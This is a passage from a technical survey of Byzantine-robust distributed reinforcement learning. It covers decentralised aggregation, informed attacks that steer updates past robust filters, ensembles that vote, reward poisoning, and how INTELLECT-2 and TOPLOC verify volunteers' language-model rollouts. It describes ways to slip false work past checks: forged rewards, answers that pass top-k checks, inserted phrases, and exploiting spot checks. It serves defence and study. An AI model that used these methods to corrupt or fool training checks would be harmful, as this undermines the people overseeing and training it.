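With a server, 13 robots send 13 vectors per round and receive 13. Without one, each robot sends its vector to the 12 others, which makes 156 vectors in a single exchange. DecByzPG needs one exchange for the gradients and more for averaging agreement, which repeatedly halves the spread between the robots' vectors. The number of halvings grows only with the logarithm of NK or of 1/ε, whichever is larger. If three of the robots are Byzantine, ten halvings can take 70 exchanges, or nearly 11,000 vectors in one iteration.

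The number of vectors per exchange grows with K², so a thousand robots would send about a million each time. Jordan and colleagues consider the logarithm crucial because without it, the burden of communication could outweigh the benefit of sharing experience.

Minimum-diameter averaging also takes too much computation for a large fleet. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest a faster method in which each agent averages the vectors closest to its own. It takes time proportional to K, but lowers the limit from one quarter to one fifth.

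A fleet could also keep a few servers instead of none. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe their earlier method, ByzSGD, which copies the server onto several machines and tolerates Byzantine faults in up to a third of the copies and a third of the workers. For a company that distrusts any single machine but can run four or more in different places, this may be a better compromise than having every robot communicate with every other robot.

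### Results in experiments

Jordan and colleagues tested DecByzPG on the same two tasks as ByzPG, pole balancing (CartPole) and spacecraft landing (LunarLander), again with ten runs of each experiment. When all agents were honest, five learned faster than one, and 13 faster than five. In the tests with attacks, three of 13 agents were Byzantine, the most that the one-quarter condition allows. The attacks were again random actions, large noise and collusion.

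The experimenters compared DecByzPG with a naive method in which agents average the gradients they receive without running an agreement protocol. DecByzPG did nearly as well under each of the three attacks, on both tasks, as the naive method did without an attack. It also learned faster than a single honest agent.

As in the tests of ByzPG, the naive method failed badly on CartPole under noise and collusion, but random actions barely hurt it. On LunarLander, random actions alone made it fail. A fault that looks harmless on an easy task can therefore be serious on a harder one, which tests on CartPole alone would not have shown.

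The experiments provide little evidence about the danger specific to learning without a server. All three attacks corrupt gradients, and none is designed to send different robots different values or to disrupt the agreement on parameters. The comparison with the naive method also doesn't show how much the agreement step contributed, because that method lacks robust aggregation as well. Testing DecByzPG with and without the agreement step, against attackers who send inconsistent messages, would fill both gaps.

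### Late messages and corrupted memory

DecByzPG assumes that all agents work in synchronized rounds and that each can message every other directly. An agent whose message arrives late counts as Byzantine for that round. This may be acceptable in a warehouse with good wireless coverage. For vehicles spread over a continent, slow connections alone could use up DecByzPG's allowance of one-quarter Byzantine agents.

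El-Mhamdi and colleagues also studied networks in which an attacker can delay any message for any finite time. An agent in such a network can't wait for all K messages, because the f Byzantine agents may never send theirs. It has to proceed with at most K − f messages, and some of these may be false while honest ones are still in transit. The table shows how many Byzantine robots a fleet of 13 can tolerate under each method.

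| Method | Messages arrive on time | Messages may be delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 3 | 2 |
| Averaging the vectors closest to one's own | 2 | 1 |
| Reliable broadcast with a trimmed mean | 6 | 4 |

In reliable broadcast, the robots compare what they have received from each sender, so a Byzantine robot can get only one version of its vector accepted. The figure of four is the best possible when messages may be delayed, because no method works with K ≤ 3f. The figure of six must depend on signatures that other robots can check, because without them the one-third limit from the Byzantine generals problem also applies to approximate agreement.

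Reliable broadcast has a constant C of 4f/√(K − f), which grows with the fleet if the Byzantine share stays the same, whereas DecByzPG needs a constant that doesn't grow. Reliable broadcast also takes many more messages. El-Mhamdi and colleagues trained image classifiers on ten machines and measured how many updates per second they completed. With the same kind of data on every machine, minimum-diameter averaging slowed training by a factor of at most 1.7, and reliable broadcast by a factor of more than ten. The slowdowns were two to three times as large when the machines had different data, because the machines then needed more rounds of agreement. These were supervised tasks, and the theory behind them does not show how many runs a policy gradient method would need.

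The assumption that a Byzantine agent can't alter stored parameters matters more here than in ByzPG, because the robots store the parameters themselves. Suppose an attacker sets a robot's stored parameter to 1,000 and then loses control of it. The robot now counts as honest, so the spread Δ is about 1,000, and the guarantee allows the mean to move by several thousand.

The actual damage would probably be much smaller. Minimum-diameter averaging gives no special weight to the recovered robot's own vector, so one exchange would bring its parameters back to the others', as long as there are at most f recovering and Byzantine robots in total. The robot would then send one more bad gradient, because the estimate after a small batch also uses the previous parameters. The method that takes less computation is more vulnerable, since a robot that averages the vectors closest to its own would keep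 its own 1,000 in the average. Jordan and colleagues do not analyse this case.

### Agents that hear only their neighbours

Many networks don't directly connect every pair of agents. Most of the theory for such networks concerns agents that act in one shared environment but have different, private rewards. Their task is to estimate the value of states under the average of all their rewards. When the policy is fixed, this task is called policy evaluation. It is one half of an actor-critic method, and improving the policy is the other.

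Wu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, proposed a method for it called Byrd-TD(λ). Each agent estimates a state's value as a weighted sum of known features of the state, and the weights are its parameters. After every step, the agent does two things:

1. It trims its neighbours' parameters, with q values cut at each end, and averages the rest with its own.
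2. It compares its estimate for the current state with the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, and corrects its parameters by an amount proportional to the difference.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of each correction also applies to states the agent visited earlier.

An agent must trim at least as many values at each end as it has Byzantine neighbours, but fewer than a third as many as it has honest neighbours. An agent with one Byzantine neighbour therefore needs at least four honest ones. The network must also be connected well enough that, if one removes all the Byzantine agents and any q further incoming links at every honest agent, at least one remaining agent can still get information to all the others.

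Under these conditions, the honest agents' parameters converge to one another. They end up near the values they would have learned without an attack, but not exactly at them. The remaining error is of order

D δ² / (1 − γλ)²,

where δ² measures how much the honest agents' rewards differ and D measures how sparse the network is. To find D, one divides the number of honest agents by the smallest number of values that any of them averages, and subtracts 1.

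With 100 honest and five Byzantine agents that all receive values from one another, each honest agent averages 95 values and D is 0.05. If each honest agent receives values from only eight honest and two Byzantine neighbours, it averages seven values and D is 13, about 250 times as large. Adding links therefore makes the values more accurate but requires more messages. A high λ also usually makes the estimates more accurate, but with γ = 0.9 it can multiply the error from Byzantine agents by up to 100. Wu and colleagues recommend a low λ when rewards differ a lot or the network is sparse.

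Some error is unavoidable when agents' rewards differ, even if every agent can talk to every other. Hairi, Fang and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* that no algorithm can always learn the value of the honest agents' average reward. Suppose that three of four agents always receive a reward of 0 and the fourth reports values that fit a reward of 1. If the fourth is honest, the right average is 0.25. If it is Byzantine and only pretends to receive that reward, the right average is 0. The other agents receive the same messages in both cases, so they can't tell which average is right. A trusted server couldn't tell either, because it would receive the same messages.

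Hairi and colleagues therefore considered a weighted average of the honest agents' rewards. They proved that if f agents are Byzantine, no algorithm can guarantee a positive weight to more than h − f of the h honest agents. In a group of 13 with three Byzantine agents, the rewards of three of the ten honest agents may not count at all. This problem does not arise when all the robots have the same task, because leaving some of them out does not change the average.

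### When only the links are corrupted

Recent work removes the remaining error by assuming a weaker attacker. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) assumes that all agents are honest and that the attacker can only change or drop a limited number of messages in transit. A few months later, *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) extended the idea to actor-critic methods.

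In both methods, each agent sends its values to its neighbours, which pass them on. An agent accepts a value only if enough identical copies of it arrive by different routes. Suppose that, in the actor-critic version, the attacker can corrupt one message at each step and agents require two matching copies. Agents then reject a false value because it arrives only once, but accept a true value sent by three routes because it still arrives at least twice.

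This works only if the network has enough routes between agents. To tolerate one corrupted message per step, every pair of agents must have either at least three routes of one or two links between them or none. The pairs with at least three such routes must also connect the whole network. The first condition ensures that if one agent accepts another's values, the other accepts its values too.

Trimming lacks this symmetry. Robot 1 may discard robot 2's value while robot 2 keeps robot 1's, which gives some agents more influence over the average than others. Lee and Panagou identify this as one reason trimmed means leave a permanent error. Their agents instead converge to exactly the values they would have learned without an attack, as long as the value estimates are weighted sums of features. A computer can also check their condition quickly, even for a large network. The connectivity condition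 that many trimming methods need is coNP-complete to check, so no known algorithm can do this quickly for every large network.

Relaying adds a lot of traffic. An agent with 12 neighbours sends 12 messages, then relays up to 12 values to each neighbour, or up to 144 in total. Each value is a single number in the Q-learning method but a whole set of parameters in the actor-critic method. Signatures would expose altered messages with less traffic, but could not recover messages the attacker drops.

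Neither method protects against a Byzantine agent. If a hacked robot sends the same false value to all its neighbours, the copies all match, so the other robots accept the value.

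## Do the defences hold against attackers who know them?

Attackers who know the server's aggregation rule have ruined policies that the rule was meant to protect, even when well under half of the agents were Byzantine. This does not contradict the theorems, which guarantee only that the gradient becomes small after enough training, so the policy may still be bad after a few hundred rounds. As further defences, the server can train several policies that vote on each action, or check the agents' reports directly instead of relying on honest reports to outnumber false ones.

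### A first test with informed attackers

In 2021, Fan and colleagues tested FedPG-BR, which keeps only the reports close to a central one, against attackers who knew exactly how this filter works. Three of the ten agents colluded, sending reports that they expected to be as far from the true gradient as the filter would accept. On pole balancing (CartPole), spacecraft landing (LunarLander) and the half-cheetah, FedPG-BR still learned clearly faster than a single agent and performed only slightly worse than with ten honest agents.

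The test was less severe than it sounds because the colluders chose how far to move their reports but did not search for the direction that would hurt the policy most.

### An attack on the direction of the update

Fang and colleagues searched for the direction in which an attack does the most damage. Earlier attacks from supervised learning ignored direction, and they did little damage to FedPG-BR. Suppose the honest reports give an update of length 1, and an attacker can move the combined result by at most 0.5. If the attacker changes only the length, the update still points in a direction that improves the policy, and the policy improves a little faster or slower. If the attacker pushes sideways, the update can turn by up to 30 degrees. If the honest update is shorter than 0.5, the attacker can reverse it.

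The test of the new attack used 30 agents, nine of them malicious, the same 30% share as in the earlier test. On CartPole, the final return under FedPG-BR fell from the maximum of 500 to 101.4. On LunarLander, the return under the coordinate-wise median fell from 219.3 to −33.3. The trimmed mean and the geometric median were also vulnerable, as was FLAME, which compares the directions of reports and discards suspicious ones.

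These figures assume that the attacker reads every honest agent's report. Fang and colleagues also tested an attacker that knows the aggregation rule but sees only the gradients of its own nine agents, and FedPG-BR scored 242.6 on CartPole against it. Hiding the honest agents' reports gives limited protection because all the agents estimate the same gradient. The average of nine honest estimates has a third of the noise of a single estimate, so the attacker can guess fairly well what the other agents will send.

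Starting the attack halfway through training still did serious harm. When the experimenters added small random differences to the agents' rewards, FedPG-BR scored below 100.

The attacker needs to know the server's rule, which Fang and colleagues list as a limitation. They did not test ByzPG or Res-NHARPG, so their results do not show how those two methods would fare.

### Why the theorem allows this

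The experiments on FedPG-BR did not meet all the conditions of its convergence theorem. For CartPole, Fang and colleagues used batches of 16 runs and set δ, the accepted chance that an honest report falls outside the filter's first distance, to 0.6. With 30 agents and batches of 16, the theorem requires a δ of at most 1/2,400. Its conditions can't all hold with fewer than 25 runs per batch. The theorem also assumes that the server makes one run per small step, while the experiments used four.

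The noise limit σ was again only an estimate, 0.06, the value Fan and colleagues had used for the same task. Their own successful experiments also fell outside the theorem's conditions, and the theorem does not cover the optimiser they used, Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter.

Meeting the conditions would not have guaranteed a good policy either. With 30 agents, nine of them Byzantine, and batches of 25 runs, the Byzantine term in the corrected bound is so large that training could end at a policy with a gradient norm of about 8σ.

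The term that shrinks with training is far larger. It contains the constant Ψ, which depends on the length of the task, the discount factor and limits on the rewards and the policy's derivatives. If all those limits are 1, Ψ is about 300 million for CartPole. Each agent made 5,000 runs in total, enough for about 312 rounds, and after that many rounds the term is around 300 million. Bringing it down to 1 would take about 100 billion rounds, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing for a training run of realistic length.

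The filter limits the error in each round. Fan and colleagues calculate that a false report that passes is at most 3σ from the true gradient. If nine of 30 reports are off by that much in the same direction, they move the average by 0.9σ. Noise alone would typically move the average of the 21 honest reports by less than 0.06σ. Wherever the true gradient is shorter than 0.9σ, the attackers could reverse the update.

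The server's own runs don't correct the error left by the filter, because they only estimate how much the gradient has changed. Fan and colleagues prove that each small step is, on average, the true gradient plus this error. With the CartPole settings, the server takes about four such steps per round, and each one adds the same error to the policy.

A simple example shows how small errors can ruin a whole run. Suppose the best value of some parameter is 10 and training starts at 0. The gradient is 1 between 0 and 2, 0.1 between 2 and 4, and 1 between 4 and 10. With a step size of 0.1 and no attack, training takes 20 rounds to reach 2, another 200 to reach 4, and 60 more to reach 10. That is 280 rounds in total, which fits within a run of 312.

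If attackers can shift each update by 0.2, they can turn the update on the gentle stretch from 0.1 to −0.1. The parameter then never gets far past 2, however long training lasts. The gradient there is small, so a guarantee of reaching a near-stationary point would still hold, even though most of the possible return lies beyond that stretch.

A shift of 0.05 is too small to reverse any update, but it halves the speed of progress on the gentle stretch. Crossing that stretch then takes 400 rounds, so training ends before the second slope. A theorem about long-run behaviour would be correct, but the company would still have a bad policy when training stopped.

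In reinforcement learning, the delay can also affect the data, because a policy stuck at 2 keeps collecting the experience of a poor policy. Fang and colleagues similarly suggest that, in their results, small deviations add up over many rounds until the policy settles near a worse local optimum. They offer no mathematical analysis of the attack, so this account is plausible but unproven.

### Separate policies that vote

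Their defence limits how much of the system each malicious agent can reach. The server divides the agents into groups, and each group trains its own policy with an aggregation rule such as the median or FedPG-BR. After training, the robot runs all the policies and combines their choices:

- If the actions are distinct options, such as left and right, the robot takes the action with the most votes.
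- If the actions are continuous, such as motor forces, it takes the geometric median of the proposed actions.

The main experiments used an ensemble of five groups formed from 30 agents. Within the ensemble, FedPG-BR scored 500 on CartPole under the attack that had reduced it to 101.4. The improvement was just as large against a much cruder attack, in which agents took random actions. On the inverted pendulum, where the maximum return is 1,000, that attack had reduced the trimmed mean to 152.7, but the trimmed mean scored 1,000 within the ensemble.

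Fang and colleagues also proved a certificate, a number of malicious agents that cannot change the robot's action in a given state. Let v_x be the number of votes for the winning action x when every agent is honest, and v_y the number for the runner-up y. The vote still chooses x if the number of malicious agents is at most

⌊ (v_x − v_y − t) / 2 ⌋,

where t is 1 if a tie would go to y and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Each malicious agent belongs to one group and so can corrupt at most one policy. A policy that switches from x to y takes a vote from one and gives it to the other, which narrows the lead by two.

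### What the certificate covers

When all five policies agree, the certificate covers two malicious agents. It covers one malicious agent when the vote is four to one, and none when it is three to two. The experiments had nine malicious agents, so the certificate does not explain the recovery to 500.

The proof depends on the number of corrupted groups, so it would still apply if all nine attackers were in the same two groups. If the server sorted 30 agents into five groups of six at random, this would happen about once in 6,500 times, and every group would contain at least one attacker 58% of the time.

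The recovery therefore depends mostly on the aggregation rules inside the groups. One experiment supports this, because plain averaging still failed when Fang and colleagues used it inside the ensemble.

It is unclear why the rules work so much better in groups, since the overall share of attackers is the same. Chance probably helps, because with random groups of six, about two of the five groups would have at most one attacker, and the vote would then need only one more sound policy. Voting can also correct mistakes when the policies make them in different states.

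The ensemble also held up when 40% of the agents were malicious. At that share, a random division would leave at least three groups without an honest majority about one time in three, so the result may depend on how the agents were divided. Fang and colleagues assign groups by a fixed calculation on each agent's ID, so attackers who can choose their own IDs may be able to influence which groups they join. A server could prevent this by drawing the groups at random and keeping the draw secret until every agent has registered.

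More groups would give a stronger certificate, but each policy would learn from fewer agents. The table shows the trade-off for 30 agents when all the policies agree.

| Groups | Agents per policy | Malicious agents covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 15 | 2 | 7 |

Protecting against nine malicious agents in every case requires 19 groups, most of them with one or two members. With groups this small, the robots are learning almost alone and gain little from federation.

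Even with only five groups, each agent needs many more samples. If all the agents are honest, a policy trained by six agents instead of 30 has gradient noise about 2.2 times as large, and with a linear speed-up each agent needs five times as many samples. The increase is smaller when there are attackers. By the lower bound for general learning problems, a group of six with two attackers needs about 2.3 times as many samples per agent as a federation of 30 with nine attackers.

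Fang and colleagues report that the ensemble performed as well as plain averaging did without an attack. But both methods reached the maximum score on CartPole and the inverted pendulum, so the final scores would not show whether the ensemble learned more slowly.

For continuous actions, their second theorem bounds how far the attackers can move the chosen action. Let w be the largest distance between any policy's action and the combined action before the attack. With five groups and two malicious agents, the combined action moves by at most 6w. This bound is much looser than necessary when the action is a single number, such as one motor force. The geometric median is then the ordinary median, so two false values cannot push it outside the range of the other three, and it moves by at most w. This theorem also assumes that there are fewer malicious agents than half the number of groups.

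Neither theorem guarantees that the chosen action is good. If honest training produces five policies that all turn left into a shelf, the certificate guarantees that two attackers can't change that action.

In *When to Intervene?*, Zheng and Chen (2026) ran FedPG-BR inside a five-group ensemble with ten malicious agents among 30. They reported that these agents reduced the LunarLander return by 219 on average while interfering in only about 6% of the states they visited. Each group contained two malicious agents, so the certificate did not apply.

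### False experience, correct arithmetic

An attacker can falsify what an agent experiences without changing its program. At the fork in the warehouse, a left turn earns 1 and a right turn earns 0, so the gradient is 1. If someone tampers with one robot's sensor so that right turns appear to earn 20, the robot still follows the algorithm correctly but reports a gradient of 1 − 20 = −19 on average. In the first example of a Byzantine attack, the same report reversed the plain average of ten robots.

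A report of −19 is easy to filter out, but a more cautious attacker could make right turns appear to earn 0.3. This gives a gradient of 0.7, which is within the range of the honest reports in the earlier comparison of aggregation rules.

In *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Etesami and Rathi (2024) studied attacks of this kind in which, by default, only one agent receives false rewards. The attacker sees that agent's experience and the policy that the server broadcasts, but it doesn't know how the environment works and can't read other agents' data. A budget limits the total distance between the true and false rewards in one batch of experience. Their standard budget was 1, which changes each reward by only about 0.045 when spread evenly over 500 steps.

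The experiments covered tasks from CartPole to simulated running, with 200 rounds of communication and five local updates per round. The attack consistently lowered the shared policy's return, and it did more damage than random changes to the rewards or an attack adapted from single-agent learning. The experiments also included a federation that gives less weight to agents it rates as unreliable.

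The theorem covers a narrower case, in which the server takes a plain average, each agent makes one local update per round, and the attack happens only in the latest round. Under further conditions, an attack with a small enough budget always lowers the shared objective. The largest loss in the theorem shrinks with the square of the number of agents, so it is a hundred times smaller with 100 agents than with ten. An attacker with a limited budget is weaker than a Byzantine agent, which can make a plain average produce any result with one report.

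A Byzantine agent may send anything, including a gradient calculated from false rewards, so a proof that covers f Byzantine agents also covers f agents with poisoned rewards. Ma and colleagues describe Byzantine failures as naive and weak compared with a carefully designed attack, but this confuses the Byzantine model with the attacks researchers have used to test it. Their criticism does apply to experiments in which the faulty agents only send noise.

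False experience can still be harder to defend against in practice, because it can push f past its limit. An attacker who cannot hack six of ten robots may be able to put misleading markers on the floors of the six warehouses where they work. All ten robots would be working properly, but there would be no honest majority because six would be learning from false experience.

How realistic these attacks are depends on who controls the agents' surroundings. Fang and colleagues leave them out of their study because they consider them often impractical. Ma and colleagues consider them easier than taking over an agent, and give the example of someone who buys a connected device, joins the federation with it and feeds its sensors false signals. Fang and colleagues are probably right about robots in a locked warehouse, but outsiders routinely supply part of the experience that cars on public roads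 learn from, as do users whose reactions train a chatbot.

### Checking reports instead of outvoting them

All the defences so far accept reports that the server can't check. But when a language model is trained on mathematics or programming problems, another computer can check a report by rerunning the model and the task, since both are software.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) used this to train a model with 32 billion parameters on volunteers' computers around the world. These computers generated answers to problems. Each answer, called a rollout, is a trajectory in which each action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word). Trusted machines then checked the answers and used them to update the policy. The volunteers shared their raw experience, so this isn't federated learning in the usual sense. Privacy was not a concern because the problems were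 public.

The checks work as follows:

1. The contributor's machine sends a compact record of the model's internal activations along with each answer. This slows generation by only about 1%.
2. A validator runs the finished answer through the correct model and compares the activations with the record. A model has to write an answer one token at a time, but it can process a finished one in a single pass, so checking can be up to 100 times faster than generating.
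3. The validator tests whether the tokens look like a normal sample from that model, and whether the answer stopped where it should. The first test can expose an answer that a smaller, cheaper model wrote.
4. It also confirms that the contributor worked on the assigned problems and didn't select easy ones.

If an answer file fails, the system penalises the contributor and removes it from the pool.

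The comparison has to allow for small differences between graphics processors. *TOPLOC* (2025), which describes the method behind the activation records, tests whether the method can distinguish between four language models, between levels of numerical precision, and between original prompts and those with secretly added instructions, such as one to always praise tacos. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a later system with a similar check, meant to reject answers from an outdated or altered version of the model. The check stores four bytes per token, based on the 32 largest activations, and adjusts its tolerance to the hardware.

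Checking doesn't need an honest majority, which is a major advantage over robust aggregation. If 90% of the contributors sent answers from the wrong model, a validator that examined every file could reject all of those answers and train on the rest, though training would be slower.

INTELLECT-2 saved time by checking only a random sample of the files, usually within a minute. Suppose the validators check one file in ten. If a contributor submits 20 false files, the validators have an 88% chance of catching at least one, but most of the other 19 may already have entered training. Spot checks work mainly by deterrence. At this rate, a contributor can expect to lose by cheating only if the penalty is more than nine times the gain from a false file that gets through. A saboteur who doesn't care about the payment may accept that penalty, so operators who expect sabotage should have every file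 checked.

The system also still needs the training machines, the validators and the servers that distribute the model to be honest. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that the services that find and coordinate contributors are centralised and could be single points of failure.

### What the checks can miss

An answer can come from the right model and still be harmful. *Hail to the Thief* tested two defences for language models that learn from one another's answers, in a setting where malicious participants supplied a quarter of the answers. The first defence checks whether every token is among the model's 50 most likely. It stopped inserted phrases and malicious code, but not false arithmetic such as "2 + 2 = 5", because "5" is a plausible next token under the model. It also had no effect on needlessly long answers that the model had produced itself.

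The second defence uses another language model to judge each answer. When the judge reasoned before deciding, it accepted only about 4% of the answers with inserted phrases, but it also rejected about a quarter of the good solutions. Without the reasoning step, it accepted 95% of the good solutions and 86% of the bad ones. None of the attackers adapted to either defence, so one that did might do better.

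A stricter check would fix the random numbers the model uses to choose tokens. If every computer also did the calculations in exactly the same way, a validator could confirm that the answer was the only one the contributor could have produced. The contributor could no longer generate many genuine answers and submit the worst. *Hail to the Thief* proposes this check for participants that all have the same model, but leaves building it to future work.

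Excessive length has a simpler remedy. INTELLECT-2 gives each problem a target length and subtracts 0.0003 from the reward for every token above or below it. A correct answer earns 1, so one that is 2,000 tokens too long loses 0.6. The penalty was meant to let users control how long the model thinks, but it also makes padded answers less rewarding.

Reported rewards can be a weak point. In INTELLECT-2, contributors' machines run the tests on programming answers, and the listed check on the rewards they report is that the values fall within set limits. A contributor could therefore report a reward of 1 for a wrong answer and pass this check. The trusted machines could catch this by rerunning the tests, since they have both the problem and the answer.

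To check a warehouse robot's gradient, the server would need the robot's trajectory, which federated learning is meant to keep private. Even with the trajectory, the server could confirm only that the robot had calculated the gradient correctly. It can't rerun the delivery, so it would still depend on the robot's own sensors for evidence that the parcel had arrived.

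## What changes when the agents act in one shared environment?

A Byzantine agent can harm the others only through its messages when each agent has its own copy of the environment. In a shared environment, its actions also change what the others experience and the rewards they receive, and no aggregation rule can reverse those actions. Some researchers therefore protect the team's shared learning against false messages, while others train teams to keep working after a teammate starts acting against them.

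### Why filtering messages cannot undo an action

Suppose two robots earn a reward of 1 if they carry a heavy crate together. Robot 1 can instead carry small parcels alone for a reward of 0.4. If robot 1 chooses the crate with probability p and robot 2 holds on to it with probability q, the expected return is pq + 0.4(1 − p), and its gradient with respect to p is q − 0.4.

If robot 2 is honest and always holds on, the gradient is 0.6 and robot 1 learns to carry crates. If robot 2 is Byzantine and always lets go, the gradient is −0.4 and robot 1 learns to work alone. Robot 1 measures and reports this gradient correctly. Even if the server ignores everything robot 2 sends, robot 2 still drops the crate. The team can then earn at most 0.4, and only if robot 1 changes what it does.

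In a shared environment, a faulty agent can distort what the honest agents learn by changing the environment itself, even when most agents are honest. Suppose ten robots share a warehouse and one parks across the main aisle. The other nine correctly report that the aisle is a bad route. Any robust aggregation rule returns something close to their average, so the fleet learns to take a detour. If each robot had its own warehouse, the parked robot would block only its own aisle.

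### Protecting shared learning from false messages

Agents that share an environment often have private rewards, as in the networks without a server described earlier. In a common design, each agent estimates the team's average reward and the value of each state. It corrects both estimates after every step, then averages its parameters with its neighbours'.

Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, proved that one adversary that skips the averaging step can lead every agent in such a network to adjust its policy to increase the adversary's reward. The adversary learns only from its own reward and keeps sending its parameters to the other agents, which average them into their own. Eventually every agent's estimates reflect the adversary's reward alone.

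For example, suppose five agents estimate a single number by averaging with equal weights. The four honest agents' rewards imply a value of 0, and the adversary's imply 10. If each honest agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards 0 before averaging, the honest estimates settle at about 7.1. If it moves only a hundredth of the way, they settle at about 9.6. In the theorem, these corrections shrink to zero, so the honest agents' rewards eventually lose all influence.

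Figura and colleagues also simulated five agents on a 6 × 6 grid. Each agent had its own target cell and lost reward for its distance from the target and for collisions. After 200 training episodes without an adversary, all five reached their targets. With one adversary, only the adversary reached its target. Its reward depended on its own position and collisions, so agents that acted to increase that reward had no reason to go to their own targets.

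The natural defence is resilient consensus, in which each agent limits how far any neighbour can shift its parameters. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2021) takes this approach, as does the trimming in Byrd-TD(λ), described earlier. In the five-agent grid, each honest agent has only three honest neighbours, one fewer than Byrd-TD(λ) requires against a single adversary.

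If a trusted server is available, it can use a robust aggregation rule instead. In Cao and Lai's *MMPG*, each agent computes a policy gradient for its own losses, and the server takes the geometric median of these gradients. Cao and Lai prove that the method converges to the neighbourhood of a stationary point when fewer than half of the agents are Byzantine, even if which agents are Byzantine changes over time.

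The size of that neighbourhood depends on how far each honest agent's gradient, multiplied by the number of agents, is from the whole team's gradient. If the agents have different goals, more data does not remove this distance. With two Byzantine agents among five, the bound also allows the geometric median's error to be more than six times that of the honest reports.

Cao and Lai tested the method on five agents that each had to reach a different landmark. Two of them sent reversed or random gradients. Summing the gradients did not work, but taking their geometric median still let the team learn. The Byzantine agents falsified only their messages and followed the shared policy when they moved, so the test did not cover agents that disrupt the environment through their actions, such as a robot that blocks an aisle.

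### Policies that expect a teammate to turn

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) deals with harmful actions directly. It models the problem as a game in which players do not know one another's types. Each agent is either cooperative or adversarial, and its type stays the same throughout an episode. Each agent starts with a prior, a probability for every possible assignment of types, and updates it by Bayes' rule as it observes the others.

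Suppose robot 2 is an adversary in one episode out of four and then always drops the crate, while an honest robot 2 drops it one time in ten. At the start, going to the crate earns 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 on average, which is better than the 0.4 from working alone. After one drop, the probability that robot 2 is an adversary rises to

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.77.

Going to the crate now earns only about 0.21 on average, so robot 1 should work alone.

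Li, Guo and colleagues interpret earlier methods as seeking an *ex ante* equilibrium, in which agents keep using the prior whatever happens. In this example, robot 1 would keep going to the crate and earn nothing in ten attempts with an adversary. They instead propose an *ex interim* equilibrium, in which each agent maximises its expected return under its updated beliefs, while the adversary does as much damage as it can. Robot 1 would then lose the first crate and earn 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 from the remaining attempts. The drawback is an occasional false alarm, when an honest robot drops the first crate and loses its partner.

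Such an equilibrium provably exists when the numbers of agents, states, observations and actions are finite, although the agents may have to choose some actions at random. Over time, the agents' beliefs converge to the true types, and the policy does at least as well as an *ex ante* one. This requires the adversary to behave differently from an honest agent. If an adversary cooperates until a critical moment, the team cannot identify it before then, though it also does no harm during that time.

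To find the equilibrium, they train the team in simulation against an adversary that learns faster than the team. They use the adversary's identity, which is available during training, to train a network that estimates the types from what an agent has observed. After training, the policies are fixed and the agents have only their own observations. The method therefore protects a trained team, but it assumes that nobody interfered with the training.

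The experiments covered a simple matrix game, a food-gathering task and a StarCraft II battle of four units against three. A new adversary learned to attack each fixed policy by controlling one agent at a time. In all three tasks, the method came close to the highest reward possible under attack and matched a version given the true types. It beat the other methods by about 6% in the first two tasks and 25% in the battle, averaged over several kinds of disturbance.

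In the battles, a single unit could also mislead its teammates. Under one of the older methods, the adversary moved away from the fighting and drew two teammates after it, which left one unit to face three opponents. Li, Guo and colleagues allowed only one adversary per episode, so their tests do not cover cooperating adversaries.

### Learning while a hidden attacker acts

*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) assumes neither a prior nor a safe training period. A central controller announces a plan for all the agents, such as "both hold on". An unknown but fixed group of Byzantine agents sees the plan and may replace its own part. The controller observes the reward and the next state, but never who deviated or what they did.

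The controller aims for the security value, the highest return that any policy can guarantee whatever the Byzantine agents do. It can't aim for the return of an honest team, because the Byzantine agents may make that impossible. In the crate example with robot 2 Byzantine, the security value is 0.4.

The main theorem concerns T episodes of H steps each, in a task with S states and A joint actions. It limits the total amount by which the team's expected return falls short of the security value to the order of

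H² S √(AT),

leaving out logarithms. The average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks as 1/√T. Adapting an earlier method directly would give a bound √S times larger.

The constants make this guarantee very weak in practice. With ten states, ten steps and two robots that have two actions each, the bound falls below the trivial limit of HT only after about 84 billion episodes. The number of joint actions, A, also grows quickly with the size of the team, and is more than a million for ten robots with four actions each. Sun and Wang give no efficient method for an optimisation step the algorithm relies on, and they report no experiments.

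Good returns also do not show that a policy is safe. Suppose the crate has two handles, and robot 1 can hold it alone by only one of them. As long as robot 2 holds on, every delivery succeeds, so robot 1 can't find out which handle is safe. If robot 2 later lets go and robot 1 has chosen the wrong handle, robot 1 drops the crate.

Sun and Wang use an example with this structure to prove that no algorithm can always learn a secure policy from such observations. In at least one of the two possible worlds, the controller's guarantee falls short of the best possible one by an average of at least one half per episode, in expectation, even if the controller knows which robot is Byzantine. The gap disappears if the attacker always does as much damage as it can, because the controller then observes the damage it has to prepare for.

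The attacker's knowledge also matters. If it sees the team's planned actions before acting, the team loses nothing by fixing its actions for each state and step. If it must choose at the same moment as the team, choosing at random can help the team. Suppose the robots receive a reward of 1 only when they choose different sides. If robot 1 always chooses the same side, a Byzantine robot that knows this can always choose that side too, so the team receives 0. If robot 1 tosses a coin instead, the team receives one half on average.

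### How ordinary teams cope with disturbances

In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger set of experiments on teams without a special defence. They simulated robot hands, groups of quadrotor drones, traffic signals and voltage control in power networks. They distinguish robustness, the return earned during a disturbance, from resilience, the return earned from the disturbed state onward once the disturbance has stopped. If someone pushes a drone off course, for example, resilience measures how well it flies after the push ends.

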